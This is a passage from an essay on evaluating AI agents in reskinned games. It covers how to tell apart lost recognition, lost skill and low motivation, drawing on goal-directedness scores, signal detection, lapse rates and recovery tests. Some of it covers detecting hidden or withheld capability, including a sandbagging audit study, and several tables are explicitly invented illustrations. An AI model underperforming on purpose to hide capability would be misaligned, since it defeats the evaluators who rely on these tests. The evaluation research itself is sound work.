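When students had only the fortress story to remember, 43% solved the problem before receiving a hint and 76% had solved it by the end. Some of them read the story after starting on the problem, but this made them no more likely to notice the connection.

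The samples were small, but the effect has held up. According to Pedone's (2001) summary of Gick and Holyoak's 1980 and 1983 experiments, about 10% of people solved the problem with no story, 30% with a story and a further 50% after a hint. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* replicated the benefit of the hint. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) found that both people and GPT-4 struggled to identify and apply the right story without a hint, though people did better.

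The equivalent test in Harbor adds the sentence "This game has the same rules as one you have played before." If the agent then does as well as it did in Orchard, it could apply what it knew but hadn't noticed that this knowledge was relevant. The sentence might also encourage the agent to try harder, so another group of runs should include an encouraging sentence with no information about the rules. If neither sentence helps, the agent may still be unable to work out which Harbor objects correspond to which Orchard objects. A mapping key can supply that information, as long as it doesn't also restore a cue suspected of motivating the agent, such as the word "golden".

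### Success without naming the old task

A capable agent may not need to notice the connection between a reskinned task and the original. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 planning problems, 45 from each of eight domains. Each problem specified the objects, available actions, starting state and goal in a formal language. They then replaced all the names of objects, actions and relationships with random strings. This makes no difference to a conventional planning program, and the best one solved 234 problems in each version.

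| Model and problems | Solved with original names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, all 360 | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the four domains it identified (180) | 104 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the four it did not identify (180) | 141 | 134 |
| GPT-5, all 360 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1, all 360 | 157 | 93 |

Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often worked out which familiar domain the random strings disguised. For example, it recognized Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, from the problem's structure. It consistently identified Sokoban and three other domains but never the remaining four. It solved seven fewer problems with the random strings both in the domains it identified and in those it didn't, so it did not need to name the familiar task to succeed.

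Identifying four of the domains may still have helped Gemini, which might otherwise have solved fewer problems in them. The totals also combine gains and losses, with seven fewer problems solved in a floor-painting domain and four more in a delivery domain. Each model had only one attempt at each problem, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

The formal descriptions also specified what every action did and which state counted as success, so Gemini had everything it needed to recognize the task in the sense that matters here. Similarly, a Harbor agent that knows what the flag, whirlpool and buoy do has recognized the task, even if it never mentions Orchard. Asking an agent "Have you seen this game before?" is therefore a poor substitute for the checks above.

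An agent can also keep most of its score but need more reasoning to do so. Gemini wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have caused some of its failures. GPT-5 solved 53 fewer problems with random names, a drop of about a quarter. Poorer recognition may explain part of that drop, but the model may also have had trouble keeping track of the random strings. The Claude agent in the vault game had that trouble and failed every episode with random strings.

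### Separating recognition from willingness to respond

A hint can change how readily an agent responds as well as what it understands. *Beyond Description* (Liu, 2025) tested models on questions with false premises, as part of a benchmark for AI systems that control robots. When the prompt warned that a question might contain a false premise, Gemini 2.5 Pro's zero-scoring answers fell from 517 to 151. Liu attributes the 366 failures that the warning removed to the model's willingness to go along with false premises, and the remaining 151 to a poor understanding of the scene. This is plausible, but the warning could also make a model more likely to object to questions with true premises, so an evaluator would have to count those mistaken objections as well.

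Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, uses both counts. Suppose that the Harbor agent sees a series of pictures, half showing a finished game and half showing a near miss, and must press a button whenever the game is finished. The hit rate, *H*, is the proportion of finished games for which it presses the button. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the proportion of near misses for which it does so. Two formulas separate the agent's ability to tell the pictures apart from its readiness to press:

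d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*))/2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A higher d′ means that the agent distinguishes the pictures better. A positive c means that it is reluctant to press, and a negative c means that it presses too readily. These invented results show how the two can come apart:

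| Agent | *H* | *F* | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original skin | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Recognition lost | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Response withheld | 0.50 | 0.005 | 75% | 2.58 | 1.29 |

The agent that withholds its response can still tell a finished game from an unfinished one. It almost never presses for a near miss, and its d′ is as high as in the original skin. But it misses half of the finished games, more than the agent that has lost recognition, so an evaluator who counted only hits would wrongly conclude that its recognition was worse.

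The agent's high c doesn't prove a lack of motivation, because c also depends on what the agent believes about payoffs and base rates. In the standard model, an agent that wants to make the best decision presses only when the evidence favors a finished game by a ratio of more than e^(d′ × c), which is about 28 here. So the agent may care a great deal about being right but believe that near misses are 28 times as common as finished games, or that a false alarm is 28 times as bad as a miss.

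The evaluator can test this by telling the agent that half of the pictures show finished games and that both kinds of mistake are penalized equally. If c falls to around 0, the agent's beliefs were probably responsible. If it stays high, motivation becomes a more plausible explanation, though the agent may not have used the new information.

Very cautious agents are also hard to measure precisely. An agent with no false alarms has an infinite d′, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of pictures of each kind. With 50 hits from 100 finished games and no false alarms from 100 near misses, the corrected d′ is 2.58. One false alarm would lower it to 2.17. Several hundred pictures of each kind would make the estimate more stable.

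Another option is to show a finished game and a near miss side by side and require the agent to choose the finished one. The agent then can't hold back by not pressing, and its beliefs about base rates no longer matter. Under the same model, the agent that had withheld its response would choose correctly about 97% of the time, and the agent that had lost recognition would do so about 64% of the time.

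## Testing whether the skill survives

An agent that recognizes everything in Harbor may still be unable to win. To check, the evaluator can split the game into parts and test each one separately in the Harbor skin. In the first test, the agent only has to fetch the flag. In the second, it starts with the flag and has to cross the chain. In the last, it starts beyond the chain and has to steer to the buoy.

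An agent can do well on every part and still lose the full game. If it needs about 20 moves for each part, give or take a few, it will go over the 60-move limit in nearly half its games. So the evaluator has to predict how well an agent with these skills would do in the full game if it used them fully. If the prediction is low, the skill hasn't carried over to the new skin. An agent that does badly despite a high prediction isn't using skills it has.

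### Measuring how much skill an agent uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this comparison into a score. Their measure, capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), is how much of the performance its measured skills allow an agent actually delivers:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return given measured skills − random return)

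Each return is an average over many episodes, and the random return is what an agent earns by choosing actions at random. An agent scores 1 if it makes full use of its skills, even if those skills are poor, and 0 if it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the evaluator has underestimated the agent's skills.

In one of their tasks, a language model must choose two blocks from a set of three, four or five and build the tallest tower it can. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model can learn their heights only by measuring, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. The instructions mention that repeated measurements can improve an estimate. Averaging four readings, for example, halves the typical error.

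To test measuring separately, the researchers asked each model for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a player that measures equally well and always acts on its estimates. Each simulated game has four steps:

1. Take the true heights of the blocks from a game that the model played.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from the model's recorded errors.
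3. Choose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.
4. Add up the true heights of those two blocks.

The average return over 10,000 simulated games is the best return the model could get with its measured skills. Choosing two blocks at random in each game gives the random return.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In a harder task, building two towers of similar height, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block in the game. The model wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so. After checking, Everitt and colleagues concluded that the longer text of the larger tasks couldn't explain the decline in measuring performance.

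Some models showed a similar gap when building. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to a given plan, but did no better than the other models when they also had to make the plan. The models ranked in roughly the same order on goal-directedness across four tasks, and this order mostly matched their ranking on a test of rebuilding a tower that falls down. A motivating prompt raised performance, but it remained well below the level that the measured skills allowed.

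GD measures only how fully an agent uses its skills for the goal it has been given, so a low GD can have causes other than apathy. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measuring.

### A worked example with two reskins

Suppose that an evaluator uses a version of the tower game with seven blocks and makes two reskins, one with shipping crates (A) and one with layers of cake (B). A block is 7.5 cm tall on average, so two random blocks make a tower of 15.0 cm. A player who knew every height would average about 18.1 cm. These are invented results for one agent:

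| Version | Possible with measured skills | Actual | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.0 | 17.7 | 2.7/3.0 = 0.90 |
| Reskin A | 17.4 | 15.6 | 0.6/2.4 = 0.25 |
| Reskin B | 15.7 | 15.6 | 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 |

The agent builds equally poor towers in both reskins, but for different reasons. In Reskin A, it still measures well when measuring is its only task, so it has the skill but doesn't use it when building. In Reskin B, it has little of the skill left and gets most of what it can from it.

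If the agent had kept its original GD of 0.90 in Reskin A, it would have averaged about 17.2 cm, so the loss of skill explains roughly 0.5 cm of the 2.1 cm decline. The rest comes from the agent making less use of its skill. In Reskin B, the loss of skill explains nearly all of the decline.

This works only if the evaluator measures the agent's skills in the new skin. If the evaluator instead used the original 18.0 cm as the best possible return, both reskins would have a GD of 0.20, and in Reskin B the agent would seem to be neglecting a skill that it no longer has.

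GD is also unreliable when little skill remains, because the formula divides by a small number. An error of 0.1 cm in the actual return changes GD by 0.04 in Reskin A but by 0.14 in Reskin B. For Reskin B, the low ceiling of 15.7 is therefore better evidence than the exact GD.

### Evidence from newer models

Everitt and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. They also tried reasoning models, but these often hallucinated the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. *GDM paper*, an online commentary on the work, argues that the benchmark already leaves little room for improvement, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scoring over 95%. If so, the benchmark can't show whether later models make fuller use of their skills. No one appears to have directly replicated the work with newer models, but two papers from October 2026 are relevant to the question.

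In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a simulated laboratory and 60 noisy measurements. The models had to find a good protein-like candidate, and could use each measurement to test a new candidate or recheck an old one. In the main version, two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38% of their measurements for repeats. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often chose its winner based on a single reading, much like the older models with their blocks. But Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used between 75% and 94% for repeats. All five models ended up with worse candidates than either script.

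The three models that repeated too many measurements had few new candidates worth trying, because most of their suggestions were unusable and the laboratory rejected them. When the researchers supplied a list of untried candidates, all three repeated fewer measurements, and two of them made much better final choices on real protein data. Giving the models a summary of their past readings hardly changed how often they repeated measurements. An evaluator who had tested only how well these models measure could have blamed their motivation, when they lacked a different skill, coming up with usable candidates.

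In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 15 recent models' scores on simulated banking tasks with predictions based on their benchmark scores. They scored each model on planning, choosing actions and other parts of the tasks, and predicted its overall score from the relationship between benchmark scores and banking performance in models from other families. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.8, well below its predicted 68.5, while Claude Fable 5 scored 70.7 against a prediction of 62.7. The ranking of these gaps stayed fairly stable when they split the tasks into separate groups.

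So recent models still differ in how well they act on abilities that benchmarks detect. But Guo and colleagues predict what is typical of models with similar scores, whereas the ceiling in GD comes from the agent's own skills on the parts of the task. Gemini could have fallen short because it used its skills poorly or because it lacked a skill that the benchmarks didn't measure. The study also covers only one kind of task.

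### When the parts give the wrong answer

An agent may have every skill on the evaluator's list but be unable to combine them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tested models on questions that require two steps, such as looking up one fact and using it to find another. Depending on the task, a small Llama 3 model failed 20% to 100% of the combined questions whose separate steps it could answer. Larger models did better, but the gap didn't always disappear, even in reasoning models. *STaD* (2026) likewise distinguishes models that can't perform the individual steps from models that can but fail to combine them.

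Failing to combine skills lowers a model's goal-directedness (GD) score, even though the problem is one of competence. Everitt and colleagues checked their logs for this problem and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, such as measuring the blocks before choosing between them. In three of the four tasks, however, the researchers had to add a reminder that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best.

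In Reskin A, the evaluator could give the agent a plan to measure every crate several times, write down the averages, then stack the two tallest. If the agent then does better than a control group given an equally firm instruction without a plan, it probably could not work out the plan itself.

The method's main assumption is that small subtasks need so little motivation that an agent that doesn't care about the tower will still care enough to measure a crate when asked. Suppose the agent in Reskin A has lost interest in crates altogether and also guesses most of their heights in the separate test. Its recorded errors will be large, and the simulation might put its best possible tower at 15.7 cm instead of 17.4 cm. Its actual tower is still 15.6 cm, so its GD rises from 0.25 to 0.86, and its indifference looks the same as the incompetence in Reskin B.

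Everitt and colleagues argue that their results support the assumption. If the models had been equally unmotivated in the small tasks, they would have appeared to use their skills fully in the large ones, and most didn't. This is good evidence that the models tried harder in the small tasks, but not that they tried their hardest. The researchers also use the number of measurements in the single-block task as an alternative measure of goal-directedness, and it ranks the models in much the same order as GD does, so effort probably affected the skill estimates too. The less persistent models may have had more skill than the test showed, which would make their GD scores too high.

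The evaluator can reduce this problem by taking the choice of effort away from the agent, for example by supplying ten readings of a crate and asking only for its height. If the agent answers accurately, it can still turn readings into an estimate, and its errors in the ordinary test probably came from taking too few readings. If it answers badly, the evaluator can offer a reward or add the suspected motive cue to the subtask. A large improvement would suggest that the original subtask had measured motivation as well as skill.

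Signs of effort can also help. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) used another model's ratings of effort and engagement, along with the length of each response. Length is only a rough guide, since a confused agent can write a lot and a skilled one may need few words. But if responses to the subtasks are much shorter in the new skin, the evaluator should be wary of treating the scores as the limit of the agent's skill.

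### What difficulty curves add

GD reduces an agent's behavior to a single average. An agent that uses its full skill in a quarter of the Reskin A games and stacks crates at random in the rest will average 15.6 cm and have a GD of 0.25. So will an agent that makes a weak effort in every game. Testing at several levels of difficulty can reveal more about how the agent fails.

A simple model of success is

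success = *w* × logistic(skill − difficulty)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when skill matches difficulty. The weight *w* is the share of episodes in which the agent applies its skill at all, and the model assumes that the agent never succeeds in the other episodes. In Harbor, easy levels might have a short route with no whirlpools, and hard levels a long route with many.

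| Agent | Easy (−2) | Medium (0) | Hard (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: skill 2, *w* = 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Skill falls to 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Agent attempts half the episodes | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Agent recognizes the task in half the episodes | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Losing skill reduces the success rate by the largest proportion on hard levels, whereas attempting only half of the episodes halves it at every level. Easy levels are the most useful for telling the two apart, because the success rate there is 88% with lost skill and 49% with half of the episodes attempted. On medium levels, the rates are 50% and 44%, which 100 episodes of each wouldn't reliably distinguish.

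The last two rows are identical because the curve shows only how often the agent applied its skill. It can't distinguish an agent that ignored the task from one that didn't recognize it. Telling them apart requires the comprehension checks, preferably run in the same episodes.

The model also assumes that an agent is equally likely to attempt easy and hard levels. Suppose that an agent keeps its skill of 2 but attempts 90% of the easy levels, 57% of the medium ones and 24% of the hard ones. Its overall success rates will be 88%, 50% and 12%, the same as if its skill had fallen to 0. An evaluator should therefore count attempts at each difficulty instead of inferring them from the shape of the curve.

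### Lessons from the lapse rate

Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, has dealt with a similar problem for decades. People sometimes make mistakes even when a stimulus is obvious, perhaps because they blinked or pressed the wrong button. The standard formula allows for these lapses:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

Here ψ is the probability of a correct answer to a stimulus of strength x, γ is the success rate from guessing, λ is the lapse rate and F describes the underlying ability. When guessing never succeeds, 1 − λ corresponds to *w*.

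Ignoring lapses can badly distort an estimate of ability. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, describe an observer whose only mistake on the strongest stimulus comes on the last of 50 trials. That mistake lowers the estimated slope of the ability curve from 1.045 to 0.560 if the analyst assumes that lapses never happen, but barely changes it if the analysis allows for a small lapse rate.

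Allowing for lapses causes a different problem when the test has no very easy items. *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a guide for users of the Palamedes Toolbox statistics program, gives an example in which even 3,000 simulated trials provide almost no information about the lapse rate, because none of the stimuli are easy enough. Curves with lapse rates of 0, 0.07 and 0.1 fit about equally well but imply different abilities. The remedy is to include "free trials", which are so easy that any error is almost certainly a lapse. In Harbor, a free trial could start the tugboat with the flag, already past the chain and one square from the buoy.

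Palamedes Toolbox also suggests using a single lapse rate for several conditions to make the estimate more precise. That would be a mistake when comparing Orchard with Harbor, because the evaluator wants to know whether their rates differ.

A high lapse rate doesn't prove inattention or indifference. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* (2021), Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues trained rats to judge whether clicks, flashes or both were coming quickly or slowly. The rats lapsed on 21% of trials with clicks, 17% with flashes and 6% with both. When the researchers changed the reward for one response, only the lapses involving that response changed. A model in which the rats sometimes tried the less promising option to learn about it fitted the results better than one in which they weren't paying attention. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* similarly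 found that monkeys learned most from rewards in the sessions when they lapsed most.

Exploring is sensible when the skin is unfamiliar, so a Harbor agent might bump into chains to find out what they do. If it lapses less often as it gains experience, the cause is more likely to be exploration or poor recognition than a stable lack of interest.

Mixing different kinds of episode can also produce results that look like lapses, as *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* showed for decisions that depend on earlier trials. Suppose the Harbor agent has a skill of 2 when the sea is blue but −4 when it is green. If each color appears in half of the levels, the agent will succeed on 55% of easy levels, 45% of medium levels and 25% of hard levels. An agent that attempts half of the episodes would get very similar results, but the cause here is a severe loss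 of skill when the sea is green. Plotting a separate curve for each color would reveal that loss.

### Estimating capability and propensity separately

Some methods for testing people estimate ability and engagement separately. *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* (2026) describes a framework that treats each answer as either engaged or disengaged and uses response times to help tell which. A very quick wrong answer to a long question suggests that the person didn't try, whereas a slow one suggests a lack of ability. The number of measurements an agent takes could similarly indicate whether it is trying, though an agent that doesn't understand the task may also stop early.

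Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, developed a related method for AI models. A capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. More of a capability should never hurt, so a single rising logistic curve can describe it. But too much of a propensity can be as harmful as too little. A very cautious investor misses good opportunities, for example, and a reckless one loses money. The researchers therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

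success = *A* × logistic(*a*(θ − *l*)) × logistic(*a*(*u* − θ))

The agent's propensity is θ, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, *a* is the steepness of the curves, and *A* makes the peak equal to 1. If *u* is infinite, the falling curve has no effect and the formula becomes the ordinary one for capability. Noisy measurement tasks with a fixed budget need a two-sided curve like this, because Karim and Keon's models did badly by repeating measurements both too little and too much.

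To measure propensities, the researchers wrote questions so easy that capability should hardly matter. They used prompts to push models from six families toward one extreme or the other, such as preferring red or preferring blue. A model that slightly prefers red might choose a red pot containing $100 over a blue one containing $101, but it would need a much stronger preference to turn down a blue pot containing $200. The propensities estimated from one set of questions helped predict behavior on other tasks, and combining them with capabilities gave better predictions than either alone.

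In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities, including intrinsic motivation and the need for achievement. They have not yet used the battery to measure any AI system. As a check, they had a language model judge which range of a seven-level propensity scale each question called for. The results were promising but imprecise, with the model matching the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and coming within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

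These methods make it easier to separate skill from tendency by using different evidence for each. A reskin evaluator can do the same by estimating skill from subtasks that leave little room for choice, and tendency from how often the agent attempts the full task. The evaluator needs to make both estimates in each skin, because a single tendency score for the agent would average over the skins and hide any dependence on a cue.

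### Brief retraining as a test of hidden skill

If an agent fails even the subtasks, a little extra training may show whether it has the skill. Shah and colleagues use this idea in their quick-tuning condition for capability. They provisionally define "quick" by comparison with learning the task from scratch.

Suppose a copy of the Orchard agent wins 20% of its Harbor games at first and 85% after training on 30 games, while a new agent of the same design needs 3,000 games to reach 85%. The copy must have started with something useful, and the simplest explanation is that its skill from Orchard had survived but didn't show in its first Harbor games.

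One objection is that a capable agent might learn Harbor's routes during the 30 games of training, rather than recover a skill it already had. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that training on demonstrations sometimes also raised the scores of models that had no hidden impairment.

An agent that is good at learning in general but has never played Orchard makes a fairer comparison than a new one. For a language model, this could be the same model from before its Orchard training. If this agent learns Harbor as quickly as the copy does, the copy's fast improvement doesn't show that the Orchard skill survived. The evaluator can also train the copy on some parts of Harbor and test it on others. If the copy practices only on levels without a chain and then begins fetching flags and crossing chains correctly, the training probably didn't teach it those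 skills.

Quick improvement suggests that the agent already had the skill, but it is weaker evidence of why the agent wasn't using it. The same 30 games could have taught the agent that the buoy is the outcome, or rewarded it for pursuing something it had previously ignored. Slow improvement is ambiguous too, because the examples may have been poor or the training settings unsuitable. The evaluator should retrain only a copy of the agent, because its original motives can't be tested once training has changed them.

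## Reading errors, effort and recovery attempts

Two agents can both score zero in Harbor but fail in very different ways. One might repeatedly ram the chain without a flag, while the other fetches the flag, crosses the chain and runs out of moves a few squares short of the buoy. The records of such attempts contain at least five kinds of evidence, and each should look different depending on whether the agent has lost recognition, skill or motivation.

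| Evidence | Recognition failure | Competence failure | Motivational cue-dependence | A case that breaks the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of error | Misuses objects, for example by trying to cross the chain with no flag | Has sensible aims but carries them out badly | Makes few errors in what it does, but leaves the buoy alone | A careless agent that skims the rules also tries to cross with no flag |
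| Effort spent | Normal or high, but badly aimed | High, especially on hard levels | Low, or spent on something else | People quit a re-rendered game when they couldn't tell what its objects were |
| Information sought | Tests what objects do | Looks for better routes or takes more readings | Ignores free information about the buoy | An agent that is confident but wrong looks for nothing, because it thinks it already knows |
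| Response to a setback | Repeats the mistake until it learns what the object does | Starts again and fails at a similar point | Stops, or turns to something else | An agent that thinks success is impossible also stops |
| Response to a blocked route | Doesn't register the block and keeps trying | Looks for another route but can't find or follow one | Leaves a known alternative unused | An agent that wants the buoy may not think of a route it has used before |

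The evaluator should compare each record with the same agent's record in Orchard. Some agents are careless or give up easily in every skin, and those habits don't explain why an agent does worse after the reskin.

### Errors under graded renaming

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, looked at errors as well as scores. They gave the language model Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time replacing more of the names of actions and facts with meaningless tokens. The rules and the shortest solutions stayed the same. A program then carried out each plan step by step and accepted it only if every line was readable, every action was legal when it came up, and the blocks ended in the right places.

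| Names replaced | Valid plans | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 of 40 (67.5%) | 0% |
| 25% | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 0% |
| 50% | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 0% |
| 75% | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 0% |
| 100% | 16 of 40 (40.0%) | 0% |

With only 40 problems, the differences between neighboring rows mean little, but the overall drop is large. Debnath and colleagues attribute all of it to malformed actions and inapplicable ones, such as picking up a block that has another block on top.

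This pattern favors misreading or lost skill over unwillingness. The prompt allowed the model to answer that no plan existed, which would have taken little effort, but it kept proposing plans that broke the rules. We would expect this if it had trouble working out what each renamed action required or keeping track of the blocks.

The position of the first illegal move could help separate those two problems. An illegal first move suggests misreading, because the prompt describes the starting state in full. If the first illegal move comes late in a plan that has already used the same action correctly, the model has more likely lost track of the blocks. The checking program also rejected plans that used one of the original names, which suggests a third problem, an old habit.

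The absence of refusals can't rule out low effort, however. The researchers counted a refusal only when the model answered that no plan existed or returned nothing. A model that wrote down the first plausible plan without checking it would also produce illegal actions, but wouldn't be counted as refusing. The prompt also reserved the "no plan" answer for unsolvable problems, so an unmotivated model had no obvious reason to use it.

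Qwen didn't refuse any of the 13 problems it failed with the original names either, so it may rarely refuse anything. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found similar behavior in other models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. The models kept reasoning through problems beyond their ability, even when the prompt encouraged them to admit they couldn't solve a problem.

Measuring effort directly would be more informative. For example, Gemini's reasoning was longer on planning problems with random names, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to explain its lower score. In the Blocksworld test, the researchers limited each response to 2,048 tokens. A model that reasoned at greater length on the renamed problems could have reached that limit before finishing its plan.

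The size of the drop is also uncertain. When Debnath and colleagues generated separate sets of ordinary and fully renamed problems, the same model solved 30% of the ordinary ones and 35% of the renamed ones. The sets may have differed in difficulty, so the comparison using the same 40 problems is better evidence, but it needs replication.

### Why recovery attempts are evidence

An agent's response to an obstacle can show what it is pursuing. The psychologist William James thought the mark of a mind was varying the means while keeping the same end, and he illustrated this by comparing Romeo with iron filings. The filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers it, they stay pressed against the card and never go around the edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds a way around.

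An evaluator can use the contrast without accepting his claim about minds. When nothing is in the way, a tugboat that is trying to reach the buoy looks the same as one that has memorized a sequence of moves, but an obstacle can reveal the difference.

### Running a recovery test

Suppose that a Harbor level has two channels to the buoy. The northern one takes 12 moves and the southern one takes 20. The test has five steps:

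1. Close the northern channel from the start of a few practice games, to check that the agent can use the southern one. If it can't, its later failure to do so says nothing about motivation.
2. In the test games, let the boat get halfway up the northern channel, then have a current carry it back to the start.
3. When it sets off again, close the northern channel with a visible barrier. Tell the agent that the barrier is permanent, and leave enough moves for the southern channel.
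4. Record whether the agent tries again, whether it changes its route and where the new route leads.
5. Repeat the test with the buoy in a new place. An agent that wants the buoy should follow it, while an agent that learned a position will go to the old spot.

To judge whether a new attempt is heading for the buoy, the evaluator should count how many moves shorten the best route still open. Straight-line distance is a poor measure because a detour may begin by leading away from the buoy.

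These are invented results for five agents, each with 40 blocked games. Each column counts only games already counted in the column before it.

| Agent | Tries again | Changes route | Heads for the buoy | Reaches it | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 34 | 32 | 30 | It wants the buoy and has the skill |
| B | 36 | 33 | 31 | 6 | It wants the buoy but lacks the skill |
| C | 38 | 2 | 2 | 2 | It is repeating a routine or hasn't registered the barrier |
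| D | 36 | 33 | 3 | 2 | It wants something else, if most attempts end at the gold lamp |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | It has lost interest or expects to fail |

Agents B and D reach the buoy about equally rarely, but they are aiming at different things. Agent C retries most often, although it behaves most like the filings. A formal calculation can also compare how well a goal-seeking account and a mechanical account explain the moves.

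### The Falling Tower test

Everitt and colleagues used a simpler test of recovery, called Falling Tower, alongside their measure of goal-directedness. A language model is told to stack 15 blocks in a single tower. When the tower reaches a preset height, the environment returns a message that the wind has blown it down and that strong winds are making construction very difficult. The model can then stop or start over.

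The ranking by average height mostly matched the ranking by goal-directedness, except for the Gemini models, which were three of the eight models in the main experiments.

In one transcript, a version of GPT-4 stopped after its tower fell at five blocks, concluding that building might not be feasible in such wind. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower fell at 11 blocks, but it wrote "I'm determined to complete this task" and built all 15 on its second try. GPT-4's stated reason for stopping was about its chances of success rather than whether the tower mattered. The environment's feedback described the wind as strong but didn't indicate whether a second tower would stand. Telling the model that the wind had dropped would help separate pessimism from a lack of interest.

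Average height is also an indirect measure of willingness to try again. Suppose that every first tower falls at eight blocks. A model that restarts half the time and always finishes its second tower will average 11.5 blocks. A model that always restarts, but finishes only half of its second towers and never gets past eight blocks in the others, will have the same average. Counting restarts would distinguish the two models.

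Starting over doesn't require a new method, so the test measures persistence rather than the ability to vary the method. A model could do well by continuing its old sequence of actions.

Another of their tasks shows that a model can recover from an immediate setback and still do poorly. The models had to build two towers of similar height while the environment sometimes replaced their actions with random ones. One model tried to pick up block *a* and got *b* instead, so it put *b* down and picked up *a*. It then stacked *a* on *c*, although it had planned to put *b* and *c* together. Its shorter tower was 5.1 cm tall, when 8.9 cm was possible.

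### Blocked routes and real errors

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Hell or High Water*. They gave language models 830 questions to answer by calling functions from a library of 4,450. Every question had at least two solutions that used different functions. The researchers disabled the first function a model tried for a solution, leaving another solution available, and told the model plainly to try a different function. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1%, and GPT-4o's from 60.5% to 38.4%. The three other models in the main comparison showed similar drops.

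The researchers sorted the failures by where each attempt went wrong:

| What went wrong | Share of failures, by model |
|---|---|
| The right function never appeared in the search results | 53–66% |
| It appeared, but the model never used it | 12–26% |
| The model found only some of the functions or used them in the wrong order | 7–14% |
| The model tried the right function but gave up on using it correctly | 6–14% |

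The models therefore struggled mostly to find the other route. When the prompt listed only the three functions that mattered, blocking one of them hardly hurt Qwen 2.5. A model could also miss a function because it searched too little, but wrong answers took more turns than right ones, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

In that experiment, agents received an error message about the problem, but their own mistakes often produce none. For example, if an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system reports success. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 real mistakes of this kind from agents' attempts at simulated tasks. It restored the situation just after each mistake and had up to 12 models continue from there, with four levels of help.

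| Help given | Runs that corrected the error |
|---|---|
| None | 28 of 1,437 (2%) |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 33 of 1,437 (2%) |
| The location of the wrong action | 33 of 1,437 (2%) |
| A repair plan | 151 of 1,437 (11%) |

If the models had only failed to recognize their situation, a notice should have helped much more than it did. The benefit of a plan suggests that many of them didn't know how to make the repair. But a plan also shows that someone wants the repair, which could have prompted a model to act if it had seen the error and left it alone. A better comparison would include a notice that asks for a repair without explaining how to make it.

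The strongest model, GPT-6.1-sol, followed a different pattern. On customer-service tasks, it corrected 24% of the errors without help, 29% with a notice, 37% with the location and 42% with a plan. Some of its failures evidently happened because it lacked information about the error. When given a plan, gpt-oss-20b told the user about the error in 61% of runs but never corrected it. It had registered the error, so it must have had trouble acting on that knowledge.

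Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues also checked whether each mistake could be undone. They demonstrated a fix for 57 mistakes, proved that 15 were impossible to fix and left another 57 undecided. Without this check, an evaluator might have counted the models' failure to correct those 15 as giving up.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) adds a useful control for tests that deliberately introduce faults, by comparing each model's results with the same model's results in runs without faults. It also compares pairs of fault-free runs to measure chance variation, and it scores noticing, replanning, recovery and repetition separately. Across 1,920 trials, models trained to reason at length acted more than their ordinary counterparts but noticed fewer faults and showed no net gain in recovery. The amount of activity after a fault is therefore a poor measure of recovery.

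### Repetition that looks like persistence

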